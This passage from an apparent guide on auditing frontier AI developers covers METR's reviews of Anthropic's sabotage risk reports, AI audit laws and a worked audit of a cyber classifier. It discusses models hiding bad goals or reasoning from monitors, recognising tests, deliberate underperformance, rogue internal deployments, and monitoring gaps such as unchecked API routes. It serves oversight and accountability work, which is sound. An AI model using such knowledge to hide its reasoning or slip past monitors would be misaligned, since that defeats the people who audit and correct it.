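Anthropic asked METR to review the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out in October, about ten weeks after the work began. METR had read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. It had also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, such as that no one had seen the model underperform on purpose.

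One item concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad plan, the model may learn to keep the plan and stop writing it down. Anthropic first answered that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

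This can happen without anyone lying. But an auditor who had filed the first answer as evidence would have relied on a statement that Anthropic no longer endorsed.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but thought Anthropic had overstated what its tests could rule out. The claim about hidden reasoning covered complex tasks, but recognising a test or concealing a motive might be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything down. Anthropic also hadn't explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data, given the precautions. These gaps didn't change METR's conclusion, mainly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

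METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had grown from one model to the next. It had permission to interview employees privately to check whether they agreed with the company's checklist answers, but it interviewed only one before publication. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview might catch a careless mistake, but it offers little protection against deliberate deception by the company. METR disclosed these limits, so readers can judge how much they matter.

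### Outside reviews in 2026

METR had more objections to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, the next major model reviewed this way. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR again accepted the overall conclusion, but it was "Uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment. It expected the model to recognise many of the assessment's scenarios as artificial, and it knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor working before release wouldn't have had that evidence.

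In May METR examined another of Anthropic's claims, that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

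METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how little that result could support. Five of the 16 respondents at first gave answers suggesting more risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of them never directly answered the question, but METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted the missing answer as a no. The lowest estimate anyone could choose was "less than 50%", so Anthropic could have written the same summary even if all 16 had thought the chance was 40%.

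METR considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use. Auditors should likewise judge the conclusion and the argument separately. If METR had reported only that it agreed, Anthropic would have had less reason to improve the survey before using it on a more capable model. Such a model, Mythos Preview, already existed by then, and METR warned that its review did not apply to that model.

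METR's May review also left out the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, so it would not have found the missing filters on the contractor platforms. Anthropic disclosed those itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) credits the company with revealing a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Still, self-reporting depends on the company continuing to volunteer bad news. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of these reports, but The Next Web pointed out in August that it had not done so.

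METR also tried examining companies directly instead of reviewing their documents. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' own AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without people's knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the access unprecedented. The access let METR reach a conclusion about systems that outsiders can't use.

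### Writing the opinion

A single verdict such as "the safeguards are adequate" invites the reader to assume that the auditor checked everything. The opinion should instead answer each of the five audit questions separately. Suppose a developer claims that an automated monitor checks everything its internal agents do and alerts staff to dangerous actions. An auditor's opinion might look like this, with invented results:

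| Question | Verdict | Evidence | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it written down? | Yes | The current policy names the team responsible | None that matters |
| Would it work as designed? | Yes, if agents can't switch off their own logs | Design documents and two interviews | Agents can't change the logging software |
| Is it in place? | Partly | Logs from nine of the ten platforms the developer listed | The list is complete |
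| Does it work under challenge? | Partly | It flagged 54 of 60 staged dangerous actions, so its true rate is probably between 80% and 96% | Real dangerous actions would resemble the staged ones |
| Is the risk lower? | No conclusion | No data on harmful actions from before the monitor existed | Not applicable |

An auditor who can't reach a conclusion should distinguish this from a negative finding and explain the reason. The auditor may have run out of time, the data may not exist, or the company may have refused to provide them. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence about one important item usually give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that item. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, they disclaim, giving no opinion at all. Brundage and colleagues go further, wanting auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without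 good reason. The auditor shouldn't give a control any credit after a refusal, though the refusal doesn't prove that the control is broken.

An audit report should treat large numbers as carefully as verdicts. After its models breached real organisations during tests, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test those runs covered. Without that information, readers cannot tell what fraction of the relevant tests Anthropic reviewed, or whether it reviewed the risky ones.

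The auditor should pay most attention to assumptions that would change the verdict if they were false. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical in this sense. In the table above, the most important assumption is probably that the developer's list of platforms is complete, because an eleventh platform could have no monitoring. The auditor could test this by asking the finance department which platforms it pays for.

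### When the opinion lapses

An opinion needs conditions under which readers should stop relying on it. For the monitor, these might be a new internal model, a new platform, a change to the alert settings, or an incident the monitor missed. The system's operator has to tell the auditor when one of these happens, and the auditor then marks the affected verdict as lapsed on the public copy.

The March 2026 review shows how easily an important condition can be left out. Anthropic had listed the claims that would have to stay true for its conclusion to apply to its next models. METR wanted it to add that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with possibly weaker safeguards. If that stopped being true, Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage at other developers was low would be much weaker, even if nothing changed inside Anthropic.

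Because people fail to notice or report some changes, the opinion also needs an expiry date. If there is a 2% chance each week of an unreported change that matters, the chance of at least one in six months is about 41%. The date should depend on what the auditor examined. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because new jailbreaks keep appearing, and assurance about governance to go out of date slowest. A finding about the board's powers might stay valid for a year, and one about a filter for a few weeks.

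The auditor should measure a report's age from the day its evidence ends. Anthropic's sabotage report (2025) relied largely on evidence up to 20 August, so by this measure it was already about ten weeks old when METR's review came out.

### Who may edit or delay it

A company can reasonably ask to correct factual mistakes and remove secrets before publication, but it is a problem if the company can also remove criticism. METR's non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. In 2025, METR understood informally that the review was only meant to prevent leaks, and it reports that Anthropic changed nothing. For the March and May 2026 reviews, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

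Anthropic didn't use its veto, and METR was allowed to tell people throughout that it was carrying out a review. That reduced the harm a veto could do, because outsiders would have noticed if the review never appeared.

The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the text, and got a courtesy draft a week before publication. But until a company had approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave the project without anyone being told. Such unannounced exits could badly distort what the public sees. If ten developers agree to an audit and three leave after bad early results, the public reads seven reassuring reports and doesn't know that the other three audits ever started.

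METR also admits that it needs good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. These choices are reasonable for a pilot that any company could abandon, but they give readers a reason not to treat the absence of criticism as a good sign.

An audit contract could deal with most of this in a few terms:

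- The auditor announces the audit and its scope at the start, and announces if it ends early.
- The company has a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to point out errors and request redactions. After that, the auditor may publish.
- The auditor marks every redaction and states whether the missing text affects any conclusion. METR did this for Anthropic's reports, and found that the removed passages had little influence on its views in March 2026.
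- The board receives the unredacted version.
- If the company revises its own document in response, the auditor keeps the original opinion available beside the new one.

The last term matters because revisions can hide earlier problems. In May, METR published an updated review that assumed Anthropic would correct its account of the survey, but asked readers to use the original review, which judged the report as METR received it. METR (2026) had also promised with its March review to publish an update if Anthropic's public version differed enough to change METR's opinion.

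### Closing a finding

Anthropic revised its report between the first and second versions of METR's March review, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. Most of these were complaints about the argument, such as reasoning that Anthropic hadn't spelled out, which a better argument can properly resolve.

If an auditor got past a control such as a filter, the finding should stay open until someone tries to get past it again and fails. A revised policy isn't enough to close it, although the study of 327 corrective actions suggests that auditors often ask for little more. Auditors should therefore state in each finding, when they first write it, which test would close it.

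The retest needs enough attempts to distinguish a repair from chance. If the auditor's jailbreak originally worked in 10% of attempts, 20 attempts in a row would fail about 12% of the time even if the developer had fixed nothing, but 50 in a row would fail only about 0.5% of the time. The auditor should also try new wordings, since a developer can block the exact wording in the report without fixing the underlying weakness. Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should run the retest.

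Until then, the most accurate status is "reported fixed, not retested". In March, METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. Anthropic announced in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. That is encouraging, but it is the company's own statement and doesn't show how often the monitoring catches anything.

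Counting completed recommendations can also be misleading. METR (2025) followed up on its recommendations about OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. It counted five of the six most urgent ones as implemented. The sixth, on clear criteria for rating a model as high-risk, was only partly addressed because OpenAI had not shown METR its thresholds or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI had implemented eight of the 17 recommendations overall, but not the only one about mitigations.

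Sometimes a company decides to leave a problem unfixed. The auditor can record which executive accepted the risk and why, but shouldn't count the finding as closed.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers object that auditors could leak valuable secrets or, if they work for several developers, unintentionally carry ideas between them. Companies preparing a merger have the same problem, and often solve it with a "clean team" of people who may see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could use them. Audit firms can use clean teams too, and can assign different auditors to different parts of a company so that no one sees everything. METR's reviews are modest evidence that such arrangements can work. METR read Anthropic's unredacted reports, agreed that most of what Anthropic had removed should stay private, and still published its criticisms.

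Security is a harder objection, because a single careless auditor could give a spy access. But the weights rarely have to leave the company's premises. Auditors can work there on company devices, with logs of what they open and limits on how much they can copy. Brundage and colleagues also describe secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip where an auditor can run a private test on a private model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. For now, an auditor who needs deep access to a frontier model will usually have to work where the company can watch, and the company may learn what the tests are.

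A cost of $1 million is small for a company that trains frontier models, though a start-up might struggle to pay it. Staff time and delay may matter more. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a four-month audit of each one would finish after its successor had appeared. Brundage and colleagues suggest a mix of periodic assessments, release reviews and automated monitoring, which would reduce the delay, but only if the auditor has already examined the company in depth. An auditor who first meets the company a week before a release will have to take most of its answers on trust.

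## Writing audit requirements into laws and commitments

A developer can reject an auditor's terms or refuse an audit altogether. A law can remove that choice, and several governments passed or proposed such laws in 2025 and 2026. But a law's wording determines what the auditor has to find out, so a badly worded law can make a paperwork audit compulsory.

### Four things a rule can ask an auditor to verify

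Most of the new AI laws concern a developer's safety framework. A rule about a framework can ask an auditor to verify any of these:

- The framework exists. The developer has published a document that covers the required topics.
- The company follows it. Staff do what the document promises.
- It is adequate. If staff do what it promises, the risk will be acceptably low.
- It works. The controls hold up when someone tries to defeat them, and the harm becomes less likely.

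Suppose a framework promises that the developer will test its biology filter before every major release. An auditor can find the framework on the developer's website and compare the test records with the list of releases. To judge whether the promise is adequate, the auditor has to ask whether one test per release is enough and which result would stop a release. Finding out whether the filter works requires someone to try to bypass it. If the framework never specifies how good the filter must be, the developer could comply fully with a filter that a beginner can bypass in ten minutes.

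A rule that requires auditors to check only whether the controls work would leave a different gap. A filter may pass its test in June because one diligent engineer maintains it, then fail in September after she leaves. An auditor who also knows that the company follows a decent plan has more reason to expect the June result to last.

### Letting firms write their own plans

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer compared three ways to regulate a firm. The government can tell the firm what to do, such as to padlock the high-level switch of every fuel tank. It can set a result the firm must achieve, such as a limit on boiler smoke. Or it can use what Coglianese and Lazer called management-based regulation, which requires the firm to study its own hazards, choose controls and keep records of how well those controls work.

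American food safety rules require a seafood processor to identify the points in its process where a hazard such as bacterial growth could arise, set limits such as a maximum storage temperature, monitor them, and record what it does when a batch misses a limit.

Fixed rules suit industries in which firms are similar and the regulator knows the remedy. Outcome targets suit industries in which the regulator can measure results, because each firm can find the cheapest way to meet them. Management-based regulation is most useful when firms differ too much for a fixed rule and results are too hard to measure for a target. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well because developers build and deploy their models differently, safeguards can become outdated within months, and catastrophes are too rare to use as a measure of safety.

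The approach relies on the firm knowing more than the regulator, which also makes it hard for the regulator to recognise a poor plan. The firm may have little reason to write a better one, especially if other people would suffer most of the harm. The Buncefield safety report that the board never scrutinised came from a rule of this type. Some laws are even weaker, such as a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals that required firms to plan reductions but not to carry them out.

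A law can combine the three approaches. It can set specific rules for whatever doesn't depend on AI methods, such as how long a developer must keep its logs and how quickly it must report an incident. The developer can choose its own safeguards, and the regulator can measure results where possible, for instance by testing with harmful requests that the developer hasn't seen.

### What New York City's bias audits measure

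Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain AI software to screen candidates have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify the candidates. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which imposes these requirements, defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes testing for disparate impact, which occurs when the software favours some groups over others in practice.

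The auditor first calculates the percentage of people in each sex and racial group that the software selects or, if the software gives scores instead, the percentage who score above the median. Dividing each group's percentage by the highest group's percentage gives its impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of software that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

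The city's rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

Gerchick and colleagues found 116 published audits, in 44 reports, from the law's first 16 months. Most reports used records of real applicants, but about 16% used test data, and some of those auditors produced scores with a random number generator. Random scores will be roughly equal for every group, however the software scores real applicants. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that contains none of its own applicants.

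Missing data can also change the result. In the example above, suppose the software also assessed 50 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150 and their ratio would fall to 0.53. If all 50 women advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues ran the same calculation on the published audits that gave the number of missing records, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing people are split in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure falls to 28%.

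### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law. Some may not use such software, and some may have sent their notices by email. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule a human decision. Two employers using identical software could therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Lawyers quoted in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* described clients who dropped their audits after the city published this definition, reasoning that people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. The study calls it "null compliance"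 when an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

Employers also had a financial reason not to publish. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that continues all year, but a bad impact ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. The published audits may therefore show better results than audits overall, although some contain bad results. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits.

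In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems. They also called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the agency. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI, sells these bias audits.)

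The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. But a candidate who doesn't know that software rejected them has no reason to complain. The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller identified.

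Unlike most audit rules, Local Law 144 requires audits to measure something close to an outcome. It still produced little useful evidence, because employers could decide that it didn't cover them, auditors could choose weak data, no audit result required anyone to act, and the city rarely checked compliance. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

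### The AI rules in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April.

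Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

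The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If major models keep coming out about every 110 days, roughly five will be released between the law's signing and the start of the audit requirement.

California passed two more measures in 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for independent verifiers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering an AI audit. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes both measures; its publisher, the Transparency Coalition, worked on the legislation. Both concern who may audit and by what standards, whereas Illinois decided who needs an audit. Virginia ordered a study of how to license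 auditors.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it meets its binding duties under the AI Act. Developers of the riskiest models promise to write a framework and to assess for themselves, at least once a year, whether it is adequate and whether they have followed it. The code also calls for independent evaluators to test the models. A developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

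The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a one-page voluntary agreement between President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they operate as intended, and an independent board committee that sees the reports. The external assessment goes further than Illinois requires because it covers whether the controls work. However, the accord doesn't define independence, set testing standards, require publication or penalise a company that does nothing.

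Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could both fulfil the accord with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she stands to gain from stricter requirements, but the warning is sound. OpenAI, for example, chose all four embedded assessors whose work it counts towards the accord.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require both a compliance audit and a separate judgement of adequacy. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as still in committee in September.

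The table shows who has to check each part of the scale beyond the framework's existence.

| Instrument | Status | Does the company follow its framework? | Is the framework adequate? | Do the controls work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | The developer | The developer | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force | No audit, but possible penalties | No audit | No audit |
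| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No audit, but possible penalties | No audit | No audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Outside auditor, yearly | No audit | No audit |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Passed in 2026 | Standards and a register for auditors | Same | Same |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Internal team and outside auditor or evaluator |
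| FRONTIER Act | Bill, in committee in September 2026 | Outside auditor, yearly | Licensed verifier, for the largest developers | Partly, depending on later regulations |

### How the FRONTIER Act would judge adequacy

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a "large" developer to have a yearly audit of whether it had substantially complied with its framework. A developer is "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models that only its own staff use. The verifier would report at least every six months.

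To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan setting out its methods and how it will keep them up to date. The bill thus applies management-based regulation to the auditors as well as the developers. The Commerce Department could revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, or if a model the verifier had approved turned out not to be safe enough. The verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but also a reason to recommend a correction for anything that might conceivably go wrong, and developers could overlook the few important recommendations in a very long list.

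The bill's definition of adequate is a bigger problem. Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Read literally, this definition would allow a model expected to produce $200 billion of benefits a year to have a 10% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, because the expected damage is only $100 billion. The damage may also fall on people who don't benefit. The regulations could set a stricter test, but two honest verifiers applying the definition as written could easily disagree.

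It also isn't clear how far the verifier would have to test the controls. The bill directs the verifier to assess the developer's "mitigation of detected risks", but leaves the minimum requirements for an assessment to later regulations. A verifier might attack the filter itself or just read the developer's test results.

The rules on reporting are better. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the government's copy. The report would have to describe any important limits on the verifier's access. The developer could remove details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms" from the public copy, but it would have to justify each redaction. Those details might include most of what the verifier tested.

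The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. A plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious physical injury. This protection might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but a merely careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence.

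### Is it too early to require tests that work?

Some people worry that a law requiring proof of effectiveness would lock in today's poor methods. Suppose a law passed in 2025 had required a filter to withstand ten hours of attack by skilled testers. After AISI researchers reported an automated attack in February 2026, passing that test would have been much less reassuring, but developers would still have had to pay for it. Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because acting early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it licenses verifiers to judge adequacy instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

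Critics argue that compliance audits reward developers for promising little. Suppose one developer's framework contains 40 specific commitments, each with a 2% chance of being missed in a given year. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. For a rival with five commitments and the same 2% chance of missing each, it is only about 10%. The rival gets cleaner audits and risks fewer fines, although it may be doing much less about safety. The first developer's lawyers will probably suggest weakening its commitments, for example by replacing "will" with "may, where appropriate".

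Compliance audits benefit from frameworks being public, because customers and journalists can see which developers promise more, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a technical threshold is too lenient. A regulator could set minimum contents for frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, and review them every year. The minimum would have to be more than a list of headings, because a developer can fill in a "risk thresholds" section with a threshold that no model will ever reach.

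Concern about immature methods is a good reason not to write a benchmark score into a statute, but it does little to justify leaving out testing. Without prescribing the method, a law can require an independent tester to try to defeat each important safeguard and report how much effort it took. Europe's rules for simulated attacks on banks already work roughly this way.

Such a law could also require the developer to state in advance what each safeguard should achieve, such as taking a skilled tester at least 40 hours to get past. The developer could choose a low number, but everyone could compare it with its rivals' numbers. The regulator could set a minimum later, once several rounds of audits had shown which measurements were reliable. Until then, the law should penalize developers only for refusing the test or misreporting the result, because a large fine for a low score would encourage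 them to train for the test.

A shortage of capable auditors is a more serious objection. If only a handful of teams can test a frontier model properly, suddenly requiring audits of every developer will produce shallow work or long queues. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by delaying the adequacy requirement until a year after the government first licenses a verifier with room for a client. But the delay has no end date, so the requirement would never start if the government licensed nobody. The Act could prevent that by setting a backup date, after which a public body such as AISI's American counterpart would do the assessments.

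### Choices for whoever drafts the rule

Local Law 144 let employers decide for themselves whether they were covered. The FRONTIER Act uses numerical thresholds, which are harder to dispute, but it lets the regulator only raise them. Its definition of a frontier model requires more than 10²⁶ calculations in training. If a new technique produced an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the regulator couldn't lower the limit to cover it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin presents the narrow coverage as a way to spare start-ups. The Act could still do that if it let the regulator move the limit in either direction after giving notice, because the separate revenue test would protect small firms.

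Auditors need a similar power to widen their own work, so that an auditor who discovers a platform missing from the developer's list can examine it without negotiating a new contract. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to all information "reasonably necessary" for the job. Developers and auditors will sometimes disagree about what that includes, so the rule should name someone who can decide within days.

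**Checks without notice.** Unannounced visits have a mixed record, but they are useful for checking anything a company could fix just before an audit. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce a verifier's findings or to see whether the developer had made a correction. These assessments would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, except that an official would have to decide to order each one. According to the Comptroller, New York City's agency could look for violations without waiting for a complaint but rarely did. A rule requiring a second team to check a random share of audits each year would be harder to neglect.

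**Penalties for false claims.** The fine for hiding a failure should be much larger than the fine for admitting one. Suppose a developer is fined $1 million for breaking a commitment, whether it reports the breach or an auditor finds it. If auditors find 10% of hidden breaches, reporting costs $1 million, while hiding costs $100,000 on average. If the fine were instead $100,000 for a reported breach and $5 million for one that an auditor found, hiding would cost $500,000 on average, five times as much as reporting.

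The largest penalty under Illinois's law is $3 million, which is at most 0.6% of the yearly revenue of any developer the law covers. The FRONTIER Act's fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. The act bans knowingly false statements in the report a developer publishes with each new model, but makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The exception protects honest mistakes, but it would be easy to abuse unless developers had to keep the evidence they relied on when they made the statement.

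Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for bias audits and found that some companies erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. They recommend a standard format, a ban on overwriting, and a public archive run by the enforcement agency. An archive would also make it easier to notice if a developer stopped publishing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would receive copies of audit reports, but the public would have to look on each developer's website.

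The FRONTIER Act calls for a yearly review of what frameworks must contain and a yearly report to Congress on whether there are enough independent verifiers. Neither would have to assess whether the audits had reduced risk. To measure that, a government needs figures from before the audits begin, which Illinois has until January 2028 to collect. These could include how long safeguards withstand a skilled attacker and how many staged escapes a developer's monitors catch.

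## A worked audit of one safeguard

This example applies the five audit questions to one entry in a risk register. The developer, its classifier and their numbers are invented. Only figures attributed to a named company or paper are real.

The developer sells an AI assistant that is good at finding flaws in software. Its risk register contains the entry "Customers obtain prohibited cyberattack help. Control: classifier. Residual risk: low." The classifier reads each request and the assistant's draft answer, and blocks the answer if it would help with an attack. The auditor and the developer first replace "low" with the testable claim that the assistant answers at least 90% fewer prohibited requests each month with the classifier than it would without it.

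### What the claim allows

Customers make about 1,000 prohibited requests a month. Without the classifier, the assistant would refuse 200 of them and answer 800. If the claim is true, the assistant answers at most 80 with the classifier.

These counts depend on some definitions, which the auditor writes down before testing anything:

- A request is prohibited if it appears on an agreed list. In a post on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic puts writing ransomware under prohibited use, but exploit development under "high-risk dual use", because security professionals do it too. If the developer moved exploit development off its own list, its count would fall without any change in what customers could get.
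- Rewordings of the same request count as one request. Otherwise a persistent customer who fails nine times and then succeeds would look like a 90% success for the classifier.
- An answer counts if it gives at least half the help that the unprotected assistant would have given. Clymer and colleagues grade answers on a similar scale from 0 to 1.

The baseline of 800 leaves out the assistant's own refusals because the claim is about the classifier. Refusal rates can differ a lot between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the developer in this example switched to a model that refused more, the assistant would answer fewer prohibited requests even if the classifier stayed the same.

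### Is it written down, and would it work as designed?

The developer's file contains a policy, a design document and a test report. According to the report, the classifier detected 98% of the prohibited requests in a fixed test set. At that rate, the 800 requests would lead to 16 answers a month, far below the 80 allowed.

The auditor first asks what "detected" means. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a detector for malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI system reads. One of the detector's three possible outcomes is to refer the case to a person. In a single test run, it caught either 94.77% or 0.80% of the attacks, depending on how the three outcomes were reduced to two. It sent 68.5% of all traffic to a reviewer, and few businesses could afford that much human review. In this worked audit, the auditor confirms that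 "detected" means the classifier blocked the answer.

The next problem is the mix of requests in the test set. Two broad labels covered 3,393 of the 3,479 attacks in the prompt-injection study, and fifteen types of attack had one example each. A detector that caught every attack under those two labels and no others would still have scored 97.5%. A developer can make its test set more demanding, as Google's researchers did for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained cyber-misuse classifiers on ordinary traffic from one Google product and evaluated them on traffic from another. They also included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and harmful requests attached to long stretches of code.

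The design also has a weakness, because the classifier evaluates one conversation at a time and a customer can split an attack into harmless-looking steps spread across several accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this among the threats its safeguards must address. The auditor concludes that the control is written down and that its design is sound for requests made within one conversation.

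### Is it in place?

The finance department gives the auditor a list of every paid route to the assistant, and the auditor compares it with the classifier's logs. One route is missing from the logs, an old version of the API, the interface other companies' software uses to reach the assistant. The developer never connected the classifier to this route, which carries 15% of all traffic.

If prohibited requests are spread across the routes in the same way as other traffic, 85% of them pass through the classifier. The other 15%, or 120 of the 800, reach the assistant unchecked. The claim allows only 80, so even a perfect classifier couldn't meet it without covering more of the traffic.

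Real products also have different protections on different routes. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers, explains that the safeguards on OpenAI's API differ from those in Codex, its coding product. Customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain also get extra blocking of individual requests. Another OpenAI control, which monitors for a model acting against its user's wishes, does not run on one older interface. Such differences can have good technical reasons, but an auditor can't assume that a result from one route applies to the others.

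The size of a gap is also a poor measure of how many prohibited requests went through it. The Next Web put the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms at 133 million chats, but that total doesn't show how many were dangerous.

### Does it work under challenge?

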